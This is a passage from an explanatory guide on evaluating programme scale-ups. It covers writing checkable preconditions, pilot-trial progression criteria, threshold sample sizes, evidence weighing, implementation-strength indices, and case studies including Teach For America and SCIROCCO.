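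The best predictor of whether a city kept the tested version was whether it had already been sending a similar message before the trial. Cities kept the tested version in 14 of 21 such cases (67 percent), compared with 6 of 52 cases (12 percent) where the message was new. The rate was 33 percent where the original staff member had stayed and 19 percent where they had not, a smaller difference that could have been due to chance.

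The researchers attribute the large gap mainly to organisational inertia. A city that already sends a reminder has staff and a routine for sending it, so it only needs to change the words. A new reminder needs someone to set up that routine again after the trial team leaves. The low rate for new messages supports this explanation, because it came entirely from cities that sent nothing. The gap also persisted when the researchers compared trials within the same city. However, they did not randomly assign messages to be new or existing, so other differences between the messages may also have contributed.

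The 27 percent rate covers only completed trials. The Behavioural Insights Team's records list another 27 trials that it began with cities but abandoned because of logistical or bureaucratic obstacles. If cities used none of the messages from those trials, the rate for all 100 trials would be 20 percent.

Effectiveness may have been necessary for scaling up, but it does little to explain why some programmes in the survey by Jenniskens and colleagues expanded and others did not. Of the 45 programmes, 40 had shown some effect in their trials, including many that nobody tried to scale up. Yet 92 percent of researchers whose programmes were scaling up said effectiveness had led to the decision. Among researchers whose programmes did not scale up, 60 percent blamed a lack of money.

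### Teach For America

Teach For America recruits graduates and professionals, gives them five weeks of training and places them in schools in low-income areas for two years. In 2010 it won a five-year federal grant of $50 million to expand. It planned to increase its number of teachers by more than 80 percent, to 13,500 by the 2014–15 school year, and to expand from 39 regions to between 52 and 54, according to the AEA RCT Registry's *Evaluation of the Teach For America Investing in Innovation Scale-Up*. Teach For America hired the research firm Mathematica to evaluate both the expansion and its effect on pupils.

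Mathematica's *Implementation of the Teach For America Investing in Innovation Scale-Up* reports that the number of teachers had grown by 25 percent after two years. Teach For America had largely kept to its core model but had missed its annual targets for growth and teacher effectiveness. It planned to grow by 80 percent over four years, so halfway through it had achieved less than a third of the planned growth. To be on track, it would have needed to grow by about 34 percent by then at a constant rate, or by 40 percent if it added equal numbers of teachers each year. The expansion was under way but behind schedule, which the 25 percent figure alone would not show.

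At the start of the 2012–13 school year, Mathematica randomly assigned more than 2,000 pupils in 36 primary schools to a Teach For America teacher or to another teacher in the same school and grade. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Teach For America's Investing in Innovation Scale-Up* (2015) reports that the two groups of teachers were equally effective on average in reading and maths, although the Teach For America teachers averaged 1.7 years of experience and the others 13.6. In the youngest classes, pupils with Teach For America teachers gained about 1.3 months more in reading than pupils with other teachers.

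Earlier randomised studies had found Teach For America teachers better at teaching maths, but this one did not. Mathematica could not establish why, but it found some evidence that the comparison teachers had improved. Without the growth figures, a reader might have blamed the weaker maths result on an 80 percent expansion that had not yet happened.

The good results come from an organisation that had grown by a quarter, so they do not show how well pupils would have done with 13,500 teachers. Mathematica warned that effectiveness could rise or fall with further expansion. Slower growth may have helped if it let Teach For America turn away weaker applicants, but the study did not test this.

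## How are preconditions written so that they can be checked later?

Suppose a ministry's plan allows a clinic to open once "staff are ready". A year later, the clinic's manager remembers that the staff were ready, but a nurse remembers that they were not. An evaluator cannot tell who is right because nobody wrote down what "ready" meant.

A checkable precondition has six parts: the quantity that matters, the threshold it must reach, how and when someone measures it, who verifies the result, what follows if the condition fails, and who may grant a waiver. A waiver is a decision to pass a gate even though the programme has not met a stated precondition. For the clinics, "staff are ready" might become this:

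| Part | Clinic version |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Doses that the clinic's nurses prepare correctly |
| Threshold | At least 45 of 50 |
| How and when | An inspector watches 50 practice doses, spread across all the nurses, in the two weeks before opening |
| Who verifies | The regional health office, which does not report to the programme's managers |
| If it fails | The clinic stays closed, and its nurses retrain before a fresh test |
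| Waiver | Only the chief medical officer, in writing, before opening day, with a reason and an expiry date |

The original phrase probably also meant that the clinic had enough nurses and that they knew how to report an injury. Those conditions need their own entries, or a full staff list could make up for poor dosing. The test comes shortly before opening because staff change. If the plan names no verifier, the manager who wants to open usually decides. If it has no rule on waivers, people will probably grant them anyway, perhaps over the phone, and an evaluator will find no record of them.

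An evaluator can look for the same six parts in the acceptance criteria that regulators set for new nuclear plants and in the thresholds that AI developers set for new models.

### Where preconditions come from

Planners can borrow preconditions from published standards. *Standards of Evidence for Efficacy, Effectiveness, and Scale-up Research in Prevention Science* includes some requirements for scaling up that are specific enough to check. Training must include a demonstration of the new practices, time to practise them and feedback, because one-off training that only gives information seldom improves delivery. Technical assistance must be proactive, since many staff do not realise they need help. Developers must supply clear cost information. A system for recording changes to the programme's core parts must be in place before delivery begins.

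Fidelity monitoring tools must also cover conditions that come before delivery, such as completed training, acceptable caseloads and an acceptable number of practitioners per coach. The standards do not give a number for "acceptable", but they suggest that one could come from earlier trials, because monitoring is most useful when staff can compare their delivery with a level that produced the desired effects in those trials.

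Most of the standards' requirements concern what the developer supplies. For example, training must be available, but a ministry could meet that requirement even if no nurse attended. Assessing whether a site is ready is desirable but not required. The standards committee knew of no rigorous research testing whether existing readiness scales predict better delivery, so a high readiness score is a poor substitute for checking specific conditions.

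*Intervention Scalability Assessment Tool* (Milat, Lee and colleagues, 2020) presents a questionnaire for officials deciding whether to expand a health programme. The tool, known as the ISAT, has three parts. Part A covers the problem, the programme, the political context, the evidence of effectiveness, and the costs and benefits. Part B covers fidelity and adaptation, reach and acceptability, the delivery setting and workforce, infrastructure, and sustainability. Users rate questions in each of the ten domains from 0 to 3. In Part C, they plot the domain scores on a web-shaped chart to show which are weak. They then recommend expanding the programme, gathering more information or planning further, or not expanding it.

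The ISAT deliberately has no total score, because a low score in one domain may be tolerable in some settings and not in others. Without a total, a high score for evidence can't cancel out a low one for workforce. But there is also no pass mark, so two officials could look at the same chart and make opposite recommendations without either breaking a rule. A completed ISAT gives an evaluator a dated record of what officials believed. It is most useful for showing officials where they need a precondition. A score of 1 for workforce, for example, should prompt them to write something like the dosing test. Milat and colleagues developed the tool through a literature review and interviews with 29 people, most of them Australian policy-makers, but nobody had piloted it on a real programme when they published it.

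A planner can also work out preconditions from how the programme is meant to produce its effects. In *Making predictions of programme success more reliable* (2020), Cartwright, Charlton and colleagues recommend writing out every significant causal step between the programme and its intended result. For each step, planners identify the principle that makes one thing lead to the next and the support factors that must be present for this to happen. They also identify derailers, which could block the step, and safeguards against them.

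One of their examples is a project in Indonesia that gave phones to community health workers who weigh young children. An app works out each child's nutritional status and sends the data to district health staff. The phones will lead to recorded weights only if the workers can use the app and accept that it is good for their clients, and mothers bring their children regularly. The next step, sending the data, could be derailed if workers have more urgent things to do.

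In the clinic programme, training should lead to correct dosing, which should lead to recovery. Training leads to correct dosing only if the clinic has the drug and a working scale for weighing patients. This step could also fail if a trained nurse is transferred, and a trained substitute would guard against that. The drug, the scale and the substitute can all become preconditions.

Planners do miss preconditions that may seem obvious. Cartwright and colleagues describe programmes that paid parents to take their children to clinics that did not exist. A US agency supported irrigation training for farmers years before the irrigation scheme would be complete, then evaluated the training's effect.

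The method also helps turn a worry into something measurable. Some programmes pay families only if their children attend school. If officials take months to record an absence and stop a payment, families have little reason to believe that absences will lose them money. Cartwright and colleagues therefore suggest tracking how long this takes. A planner would still have to choose a threshold, such as 30 days.

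No list of support factors is complete, and Cartwright and colleagues suggest adding a question mark to the diagram as a reminder. Different sets of factors can also produce the same result, so an evaluator who finds a support factor missing should check whether something else replaced it. The worked examples draw on existing programmes and published accounts rather than new research, so they show how to use the method but do not test whether it improves predictions.

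### Progression criteria in pilot trials

Medical researchers set similar preconditions, called progression criteria, for following a small pilot trial with a full one. The pilot can be the first phase of the main trial (an internal pilot) or a separate study (an external pilot). *Three-outcome designs for external pilot trials with progression criteria* describes the simplest form, in which researchers compare an estimate from the pilot, such as the recruitment rate, with a threshold. They go ahead if the estimate is above the threshold and otherwise stop.

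A "traffic light" adds a middle option. Green means go, amber means amend the plan, and red means stop. *Effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of a sustainable obesity prevention programme for preschool children*, the protocol for a trial of the HENRY programme, contains a good example. The condition is green if at least 80 percent of the centres assigned to deliver HENRY have started by the end of month 27, and red if fewer than 50 percent have. A centre has started once it has delivered one session to parents. Because the percentage is based on all assigned centres, nobody can improve the result later by dropping those that never began.

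Other criteria are harder to apply. *Sports-based mental health promotion for adolescents in rural Nepal* sets a criterion that coaches should complete at least 75 percent of the activities "in each session" to a satisfactory standard. Coaches did so in 146 of the 191 observed sessions, or 76 percent. If "each" means every session, the pilot failed the criterion because coaches fell short in 45 sessions. It passed if three-quarters of sessions are enough, but the criterion does not include a threshold for the share of sessions.

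*Enhanced psychosocial assessment and rapid follow-up care*, a trial with people who came to emergency departments after self-harm or with suicidal thoughts, includes an action for each colour. An amber result, for example, means evaluating the position with the steering committee and the funder. But for delivery of the care, green is above 70 percent and amber is 50 to 69 percent, so a result of exactly 70 percent has no colour.

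A precondition should also specify in advance that missing data count as not met, because otherwise a site could avoid failing by keeping poor records. In *Hospital-based caregiver intervention for people following hip fracture surgery (HIP HELPER)*, a green result required more than 90 percent of participants to keep using the programme after leaving hospital. The researchers could not judge whether this was met because too few caregivers' logs were available.

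*Progression from external pilot to definitive randomised controlled trial* (Mellor, Eddy and colleagues, 2021) examined 160 publications on external pilots from 2018 and 2019. Only 28 percent gave a reason for their progression criteria, 8 percent reported who had set them, and 22 percent reported who would judge them.

Mellor and colleagues found an earlier protocol or registration for 36 of the 37 completed trials. Only 10 of these records contained the same criteria as the published results, while 22 contained none and 4 contained different ones. Some researchers may have set their criteria in a document that Mellor and colleagues did not examine, such as a funding application. But peer reviewers had pointed out that six of the manuscripts reporting results contained no criteria. The published versions did contain criteria, which the researchers probably added when they already knew the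 results. The share of all such trials with criteria set in advance is likely to be even lower, because Mellor and colleagues included only publications that reported criteria and excluded 251 that had no explicit ones.

Researchers who set criteria late can at least say so. *Tele-Group Cognitive Behavioural Family Intervention for Schizophrenia-Spectrum Disorders and Their Caregivers* reports that the trial's criteria were set retrospectively and that the researchers had no local data to base the thresholds on. Readers can then treat a result that meets the criteria as a description of the trial rather than a test it passed.

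Missing a criterion usually did not rule out a full trial. After 30 of the 37 completed pilots, researchers reported that a full trial was feasible or that they intended to proceed, although only 17 pilots had met all their criteria. The 30 included 9 of the 13 pilots that met only some criteria and 3 of the 4 that met none.

The gate may still have worked, because 28 of the 30 planned to change the design of the full trial, which is a legitimate response to a missed criterion. However, at least 15 of the 17 pilots that met every criterion also led to planned changes, so planned changes alone do not show that researchers fixed the problems behind the misses. An evaluator would need to match each missed criterion to a specific remedy.

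### A threshold needs a sample size

In the dosing test, the ministry wants nurses to prepare at least 90 percent of doses correctly, but an inspector sees only 50 of them. Let *p* be the share of all doses that a clinic's nurses would prepare correctly. If the checks are independent, the clinic's chance of passing is

P(pass) = Σ C(50, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)⁵⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 45 to 50

Here C(50, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the 50 doses are correct. A clinic with a true rate of 80 percent passes about 5 percent of the time, one at 90 percent passes about 62 percent of the time, and one at 95 percent passes about 96 percent of the time. If all 450 clinics in the ministry's last expansion had a true rate of 80 percent, about 22 of them would pass by luck. About 38 percent of clinics at exactly 90 percent would fail.

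The same 90 percent threshold works very differently with more or fewer checks:

| True rate | Passes 9 of 10 | Passes 45 of 50 | Passes 180 of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 38% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 90% | 74% | 62% | 56% |
| 95% | 91% | 96% | over 99% |

With 10 checks, more than a third of clinics at 80 percent would pass. With 200 checks, almost none would pass, but the inspector would need four times as long as with 50.

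Raising the threshold is cheaper than adding checks, but it turns away more good clinics. If the ministry required 49 correct doses out of 50, a clinic that gives 90 percent of doses correctly would pass 3 percent of the time, but one that gives 95 percent correctly would fail 72 percent of the time. The ministry should choose the threshold according to whether passing a bad clinic or failing a good one is worse. For a drug that is dangerous at the wrong dose, it may reasonably prefer to delay some good clinics.

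Retests also weaken the threshold. A clinic at 80 percent that takes the test three times without improving has about a 14 percent chance of passing at least once. The ministry should therefore require retraining before a retest, and inspectors should record every attempt.

By contrast, requiring several preconditions makes a clinic more likely to fail. The publications in Mellor and colleagues' review averaged four criteria each. A clinic with a true rate of 95 percent on each of four independent tests like this one will pass all four only about 86 percent of the time.

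Pilot trials often have too few people to show whether the true value is above or below a threshold. In *Feasibility of the outdoor mobility intervention for older adults after hip fracture*, 12 of 16 participants (75 percent) received all three planned support elements at least once, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 50 to 90 percent. The trial also recruited 46 of 180 eligible people (26 percent), below the 30 percent minimum for going ahead with amendments. The interval for recruitment runs from about 20 to 32 percent, so the true rate could have just met the minimum.

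These calculations, like the rule of three, assume that cases are independent, but a nurse who misreads the dosing chart may make the same mistake every time. In a clinic with ten nurses, five checks on each nurse are therefore stronger evidence about the clinic than fifty checks split between two of them.

### Fixed thresholds or judgement?

People under pressure may loosen a standard, as NASA did with O-ring damage, and a fixed threshold makes this harder. Managers who have announced a clinic's opening date face a similar temptation, and a number they agreed to earlier is harder to dispute than a general sense that the clinic is nearly ready.

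Specialists in pilot trials generally advise against treating thresholds as strict rules. In *Recommendations for progression criteria during external randomised pilot trial design*, Mellor, Albury and colleagues (2023) prefer guidelines because estimates from small samples are uncertain and researchers cannot foresee everything that will happen during a pilot. They say a red result may show a major problem that needs urgent attention, but does not necessarily mean that the full trial is impossible.

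The HIP HELPER trial was supposed to stop if fewer than 50 percent of participants received the treatment as planned. The result was 48 percent, which the researchers attributed partly to COVID-19. Abandoning a trial over two percentage points during a pandemic would be odd. But the trial also randomised only 11 percent of eligible patients, well below the 20 percent needed to avoid stopping. Each miss needs its own explanation, and people who want to continue can usually find one. *Consolidated guidance for behavioral intervention pilot and feasibility studies* allows researchers to depart from their criteria if they are confident that a proposed solution will address the problem. That test is weak if the people judging the solution also want to proceed.

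*Inclusion of progression criteria in external randomised pilot trials* found that about half of the funding applications that used stop-go thresholds also listed other considerations, many of them not numerical. This allows for judgement, but a later reader cannot tell whether the applicants followed their own rule unless they explain how much weight the other considerations carry.

Mistakes also do less harm in pilot trials, where this advice comes from. Researchers who go ahead too readily usually end up with a full trial that recruits too few people and wastes money, whereas the ministry may expose thousands of patients to nurses who cannot give the drug safely. For preconditions that guard against serious harm, the ministry should keep the threshold fixed and allow exceptions only through a written waiver from someone who does not gain from opening the clinic. An official could then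 waive the dosing test for a clinic that scored 44, stating that the inspector's scale was faulty, and an evaluator could later check that claim.

Strict thresholds also have drawbacks. The prevention standards committee acknowledged the objection that its requirements, though each reasonable, could together rule out most programmes that might help people. The ministry should therefore set fixed thresholds only for conditions it has good reason to think matter, and treat the rest as guidelines.

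An official needs no waiver to use their judgement to be more cautious than the preconditions require. For example, if counterfeit versions of the drug appear in a district, an official should be free to keep its clinics closed even if every nurse there scored 50 out of 50.

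## How do evaluators find out whether the preconditions held?

An evaluator who arrives a year after the ministry opened its clinics cannot inspect them as they were on opening day and has to rely on documents, what is still visible in the clinics, and people's memories, all of which can mislead. It makes sense to start with what the decision-makers knew on the day of the gate decision, then compare dated records with the stated conditions, visit a sample of sites, and interview people with different interests in the answer. The evaluator then gives a verdict on each condition.

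### What the decision-makers knew

The evaluator first finds the date of the gate decision and collects the information the decision-makers had then, such as meeting papers, inspection results and emails from the preceding days. The evaluator also needs the precondition as it was worded on that date, since people sometimes revise criteria once they know the results. The ministry's current copy of a document may include later corrections, so an old email attachment can be better evidence than the official file.

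The evaluator should report both whether each precondition held and what the officer who approved the expansion had reason to believe. Suppose the chief medical officer approved 50 clinics on 1 March after reading that every clinic had passed the dosing test, but an inspector had invented some of the scores. The precondition failed even though the officer decided sensibly, and the ministry needs to fix its inspections. If the officer never asked about the drug supply but every clinic happened to have the drug, that precondition held, but the officer approved the clinics without checking and may do the same at the next gate.

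### Records, visits and interviews

Next, the evaluator makes a table with one row per clinic and one column per condition. Each entry needs the date of the event and the date when someone recorded it. Suppose a clinic scored 46 out of 50 on the dosing test, but the inspector watched those doses five weeks before the clinic opened. The clinic did not meet the condition, because the ministry required a test in the final two weeks before opening. A certificate that a manager typed up in June for a February course is weaker evidence than one from February.

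Records that people keep for other purposes are often more reliable. For example, a clerk who reimburses nurses for travelling to a course has no stake in whether their clinic opens.

Even an accurate record may describe something other than the condition. *The RE-AIM framework-based evaluation of the implementation of the Maternal and Child Health Handbook program in Angola* checked 89 health facilities against targets for introducing a handbook for mothers. Project records showed that 84 of them had taken part in a course for trainers. But the facilities scored poorly on how faithfully they had then trained their own health workers, and only 32.5 percent met the target for using the handbook. An evaluator who took attendance at the trainers' course as proof that staff were trained would have been far too optimistic.

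Visits can correct this kind of mistake, but evaluators mostly see current conditions, so visits are most useful just before a gate or for conditions that must continue to hold. Evaluators can also find some evidence of past conditions during a visit, such as a stock card with daily entries.

The evaluator should choose the clinics at random, because managers tend to suggest their best ones. By the rule of three, if 30 randomly chosen clinics all have the drug, up to about 10 percent of clinics could still lack it. If 60 all have it, that limit falls to about 5 percent. Visiting clinics with gaps in their records is also worthwhile, but the evaluator should report those results separately, since they do not represent the rest.

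Unannounced visits are better where possible, because a clinic with a week's notice can borrow drugs from its neighbour or put its best nurse on duty. But on a surprise visit, the person with the key may be on leave, and staff may have to keep patients waiting. One compromise is to tell every clinic the month of the visit but not the day.

Interviews can fill gaps in records and visits. The manager who wanted to open, the nurse who had to give the drug and the drug's supplier may all remember opening day, but they would benefit from different answers. The evaluator should interview them separately and ask about specific events, such as who taught the course and how many days it lasted. Asking whether the staff were ready invites an opinion. A manager's admission that the course ended a day early is stronger evidence than a claim that it went well, because the admission doesn't benefit the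 manager.

The people a programme serves can also provide useful evidence. *Measuring implementation strength* (Hargreaves, Goodman and colleagues, 2015) describes an evaluation of Ethiopia's Health Extension Programme that scored each ward on mothers' reports of contact with four parts of the programme. Mothers may forget a visit, but they have less reason than health workers to report one that didn't happen.

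### Weighing each piece of evidence

Process tracing, a method that political scientists use to study single cases, offers a way to combine all this. For each piece of evidence, the evaluator asks how likely it would be if the condition had held, and how likely if it had not. Only the ratio between the two matters:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the condition held / chance if it did not)

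Suppose the evaluator is looking for three documents about the nurses' training. The chances below are invented.

| Document | Chance of finding it if the nurses finished the course | Chance if they did not | Finding it multiplies the odds by | Not finding it multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training certificates in the manager's file | 95% | 60% | 1.6 | 0.13 |
| Travel claims for the dates of the course | 80% | 5% | 16 | 0.21 |
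| An email from the trainer about a nurse who had to retake the final test | 10% | 0.5% | 20 | 0.90 |

The certificates, if present, are weak evidence that the course finished, because a manager under pressure might file them anyway. If they are missing, though, the evaluator should be suspicious. Researchers call this a hoop test, because a claim must pass it to remain plausible but gains little support by passing. The email is a smoking-gun test. It would be hard to explain if the course had never finished, but few courses would produce one, so its absence means almost nothing.

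If the evaluator starts out 70 percent confident that the nurses finished, finding the certificates raises this to 79 percent. Finding the travel claims as well raises it to 98 percent. If the certificates are there but the travel claims are missing, confidence falls to 44 percent, even though the manager's file looks complete.

Evaluators rarely know these chances and may disagree about them. Writing down their estimates at least shows where they disagree, and rough estimates are often enough to show that a document proves very little. A more serious problem is counting the same evidence twice. If the certificates, the annual report and the minister's speech all rely on one manager's spreadsheet, they count as one piece of evidence.

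Evaluators also need to consider why a record is missing. If clinics always keep travel claims for five years, a missing claim suggests that nobody travelled. But if the archive flooded, the claim would be missing whether or not anyone travelled, so the evaluator can't infer anything from its absence.

### Three verdicts

For each condition at each site, the evaluator should give one of three verdicts: held, did not hold, or not shown. "Not shown" applies when the evidence would be about as likely whether or not the condition held, or when it leans one way but too weakly to rely on. Without this option, the evaluator has to guess, and readers of the results table can't tell the guesses from the findings.

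The earlier advice to count missing data as not met still applies at the gate, where the safe response to a lost test result is to keep the clinic closed. An evaluator looking back has a different job. If the clinic opened without a test result and nobody can now establish how well its nurses gave the drug, their competence is not shown, but the evaluator can still say with confidence that the ministry broke its own rule by letting the clinic open.

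Reports should keep unsettled cases in the denominator. Suppose a condition held at 31 of 50 clinics, did not hold at 6, and is unsettled at 13. The true share of clinics where it held is between 62 and 88 percent. Leaving out the 13 would give 84 percent, which is near the top of that range. In the Angolan study, 71 facilities met the target for distributing the handbook, 15 did not, and 3 had no applicable result. The published rate of 82.6 percent leaves out those three. Including them lowers the rate to 80 percent, a small change only because so few results were missing.

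Each verdict also needs a date. If a clinic's nurses finished training after the gate, evaluators record the precondition as "did not hold" at the gate and "held" on the day the nurses finished.

### Fidelity and implementation strength

Evaluators often combine many observations into a score. To score fidelity, meaning how closely staff followed the plan, they list the core parts of the programme, observe whether staff deliver each one, and calculate the percentage delivered. For example, an observer might watch 20 consultations and look for six core actions in each, such as weighing the patient and recording the dose. If nurses perform 102 of the 120 actions, their fidelity is 85 percent.

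Implementation strength measures how much input and support people put in place to deliver a programme. Hameed, Avan and Uddin (2026), in *Conceptualisation and application of implementation strength in public health programmes within health systems*, explain that fidelity has a maximum, perfect adherence to the plan, whereas strength in theory has none. If the ministry doubles supervisor visits, strength rises even if nurses follow the dosing schedule exactly as before. They reviewed 62 studies and found that researchers often confuse the two.

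One index comes from a collaboration between the Last Ten Kilometers project in Ethiopia and the IDEAS project at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine. Tiruneh, Karim and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of implementation strength of basic emergency obstetric and newborn care*, used it to score 134 rural health centres on their emergency care for mothers and newborns. It has 12 items:

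| Item | What the researchers recorded | Source | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained staff | Number of staff with training in this care | Interview | 1/12 |
| Laboratory tests | How many of 5 were available | Interview | 1/12 |
| Equipment | How many of 6 types worked | Interview and observation | 1/12 |
| Drugs | How many of 7 types were available | Interview and observation | 1/12 |
| Ambulance | Whether one was available 24 hours a day | Interview | 1/12 |
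| Maternity waiting home | Whether there was one in or near the centre | Interview and observation | 1/12 |
| Referral coordinator | Whether one was available 24 hours a day | Interview | 1/12 |
| Infection prevention | Amenities and practices such as handwashing | Interview and observation | 1/12 |
| Four emergency procedures | Whether staff had performed each in the past three months | Interview | 4 × 1/12 |

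The four procedures are removing retained tissue after a pregnancy, removing the placenta by hand, assisting a vaginal birth and resuscitating a newborn. Because the items use different units, the researchers divided each one by its standard deviation, a measure of how much the centres differed on it. They added the results with equal weights and rescaled the total to run from 0 to 10. The average score rose from 4.3 in April 2013 to 6.7 in July 2015, and centres whose scores rose more tended to have larger increases in births.

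The index is a good guide to which centres need support, but it would be a poor test of preconditions. Eight of the 12 items come from interviews alone, mostly with staff who may want their centre to look good. Scores on the procedure items also depend on which patients arrive. A capable centre with no newborn in need of resuscitation during those three months would get no credit for that item, though "not shown" would be a fairer rating. The researchers left out three other emergency treatments because the index already included the drugs they require, but having a drug in stock does not show that anyone can give it correctly.

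Other researchers choose different weights. Kabadi (2015), in *Towards a new method for evaluating large-scale maternal health programmes*, asked maternal health experts about the weights, and they gave human resources more than the other parts of the health system. The index in *Evaluating the implementation of the Primary Health Integrated Care Project for Chronic Conditions*, a Kenyan study, weights seven activities at one-seventh each. It scores a facility at each point in time, which makes it easier to recover the score on the date of a gate.

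Some measures of strength reflect the preconditions much less directly. Hargreaves and colleagues describe one for Avahan, an HIV prevention programme in India, that used cumulative spending per infected person in each district. Spending is good evidence that someone attempted an expansion, but a district could spend heavily without training its staff.

Few researchers test how well their indices work. Of the 45 studies in Hameed and colleagues' review that built a composite index, only 13 reported on its measurement properties, mainly whether its items tended to rise and fall together. Tiruneh and colleagues were among those who did, and their index just passed the usual standard. Such consistency is useful if the items all reflect one underlying quality, but preconditions need not be related, since a clinic can have excellent nurses and no drugs.

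### Why averages mislead

The fidelity score of 85 percent could conceal a serious dosing problem. Suppose all 18 missed actions were the same one, weighing the patient. The nurses then weighed only 2 of their 20 patients, and if the dose depends on weight, the other 18 may have received the wrong amount. The score would still be high because it also counts actions the nurses did consistently, such as record-keeping.

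The same thing happens across a whole site. On an index of 12 equally weighted items, a clinic with full marks on 11 and zero for its drug supply would score 9.2 out of 10. Giving the drug supply more weight would lower the score, but the other items could still compensate. If a condition is necessary, the evaluator needs a separate rule that a site fails if it doesn't meet it, whatever its total score.

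Averages across sites hide failures as well. Suppose an expansion has five necessary conditions and 95 percent of sites meet each one. If the conditions are independent, the share of sites that meet all five is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

Out of 500 clinics, about 387 are ready and 113 are not, even though a progress report could accurately list 95 percent of clinics as meeting each of the five conditions. For 95 percent of clinics to meet all five conditions, about 99 percent would have to meet each one.

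Real conditions are seldom independent, because a badly run clinic may fail several at once. If the same 25 clinics fail all five conditions, 475 are ready. If every failure falls on a different clinic, only 375 are. The average clinic meets 4.75 of the five conditions in all of these cases, so the ministry cannot work out from the average how many clinics are ready. It needs somebody to check all five conditions at the same clinics.

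A national average can also hide differences between places. In *Measuring Implementation Strength for Integrated Community Case Management in Malawi*, Heidkamp, Hazel and colleagues (2015) interviewed community health workers by mobile phone about a programme for treating childhood illnesses. Every measure of implementation strength varied widely, both between and within districts. If the check had used only the national average, weak districts could have passed because strong ones raised it.

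### SCIROCCO

Fidelity can apply to the work of spreading a programme as well as to the programme itself. *Implementation and scale-up of physical activity and behavioural nutrition interventions* defines it separately for the people who deliver a programme to participants and for the people who support its expansion. If an exercise programme spreads by training local coaches, the first definition concerns how the coaches run their sessions, and the second concerns whether they received the training that the scale-up plan called for.

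Grooten, Fabbricotti and colleagues (2020) measured the second kind in *Assessment of the implementation fidelity of a strategy to scale up integrated care*. They studied SCIROCCO, an EU-funded project to help regions spread integrated care, which brings health and social services together. The regions were the Basque Country, Norrbotten in Sweden, Puglia in Italy, Olomouc in the Czech Republic, and Scotland.

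The strategy had three steps. Each region first assessed promising local practices and what a health system would need to adopt them. It then rated its own system from 0 to 5 on 12 dimensions. Finally, the project paired regions with similar or complementary strengths, and the paired regions visited each other and wrote action plans.

The researchers interviewed 12 project members, held a focus group after each of the five study visits, surveyed participants and examined project documents. To compare the project with its plan, they looked at what the regions did, how often, how long it took and who took part.

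The evaluators concluded that the regions had carried out all three steps with acceptable fidelity. The regions completed 32 initial assessments against a target of 30, all five self-assessments, and seven action plans against a target of at least five. They also departed from the plan in some ways. The regions assessed their 15 selected practices twice, partly because the first results varied so much. One practice missed the second round because it had already become routine nationally. Olomouc did not coach another region because it had scored low on every dimension.

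The last step took place six months late, which counts against fidelity. But planning the visits depended on results from the first two steps, so keeping to the timetable would have meant pairing regions without the evidence to match them well. An evaluator checking preconditions might count the delay in the project's favour.

The verdict of "acceptable" is hard to check because the researchers did not give a threshold for it. The project also worked out many of its methods along the way, including how many local experts should take part, so the researchers were partly measuring it against targets set after it began. They were also partners in the project, although they say they did not interfere with its implementation. They had planned to collect data throughout, but because of time pressure they heard from only one regional partner during the work and from the rest at the end. The paper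 also gives the second round of assessments as 107.7 percent of the target, but 14 out of 15 is 93 percent.

The regions were also supposed to share their action plans online and promote the results of the visits. The researchers could not find details of either activity, so both count as "not shown".

A project can follow its plan closely without meeting its preconditions. The evaluation protocol, *A scaling-up strategy supporting the expansion of integrated care* (Grooten, Alexandru and colleagues, 2019), required each selected practice to be a strategic initiative with an existing commitment behind it. The later study lists six criteria the project used to assess the practices, including cost and strength of evidence but not existing commitment. Readers can therefore learn that the regions assessed 15 practices, but not whether all 15 were eligible.

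### Which checks come first?

Checks cost money, so evaluators in public health often work in steps. They first look at provision, such as whether clinics have a drug and someone who can give it. Next they look at use, or whether patients come. Then they measure what share of the people who need the drug receive it. Public health researchers usually call this share coverage, and it is the same as reach as defined earlier. Evaluators pay for a study of impact only if all three look adequate.

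The order works because each step depends on the one before; patients cannot use a drug that never arrived, for example. *Measuring implementation strength* (Bobrova, 2012), a literature review for the IDEAS project, cites earlier researchers who found that weak implementation is a common reason for a lack of impact.

Suppose a survey of clinics costs $50,000, an impact study costs $2 million, and there is a one in four chance that most clinics never received the drug. If the ministry would cancel the study after learning this, the survey saves $500,000 on average, ten times its cost.

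Earlier checks are still necessary when a later step shows a good result. Kabadi studied two maternal health programmes in 23 Tanzanian districts. Coverage of antenatal care averaged 80 percent, but its implementation strength averaged only 41 percent. For emergency obstetric care, the averages were 64 percent and 40 percent. The two scales measure different things, so the size of the gap means little. But an evaluator who checked only whether women were using the services could have missed how weakly the districts were supporting them.

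Some tasks have to start before their turn in the sequence. If the ministry may later want to measure impact, it has to record patients' health before the clinics open, because nobody can collect that baseline afterwards. It also has to watch for injuries from the first day, since even a programme that reaches very few patients can harm them.

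## When a programme disappoints at scale, was the idea wrong or were its preconditions missing?

Suppose the ministry's 500 clinics have been open for two years, and patients there are no healthier than patients elsewhere. The treatment may not work in ordinary clinics, in which case the ministry should stop paying for it. But the clinics may instead have lacked trained nurses or a steady supply of the drug, and the ministry would then be abandoning the treatment before anyone had properly tried it.

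A theory failure is when a programme disappoints although staff delivered it as intended, and an implementation failure is when poor delivery is to blame. Someone who mistakes an implementation failure for a theory failure makes a type III error, which means judging an idea by a programme that nobody properly delivered. The name follows on from statisticians' type I error (finding an effect that does not exist) and type II error (missing one that does). The term is at least four decades old, since Rezmovic (1982) re-examined type III error in a field experiment in *Program implementation and evaluation results*. Mitroff and Bonoma use "error of the third kind" for running the wrong experiment, so it is worth checking which meaning a writer intends.

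Even a careful study can make a type III error. Researchers could compare patients at the 500 clinics with perfectly matched patients elsewhere, record every death correctly and still conclude that the drug failed when the clinics had none in stock. Checking provision before impact, as the previous section recommends, catches many of these errors early. But evaluators often have to explain a disappointing result after the fact, and Oddsdóttir (2014), in *Evaluations of scaling up*, had difficulty finding rigorous evaluations of the scaling-up process.

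### Contract teachers in Kenya

Most teachers in Kenya's state primary schools are civil servants with permanent jobs. A contract teacher costs less and, in theory, has to teach well to keep the job. Trials in Kenya and India had found that contract teachers raised test scores. In 2009 the Kenyan government announced that it would fund schools to hire them. *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of the plan during its pilot phase.

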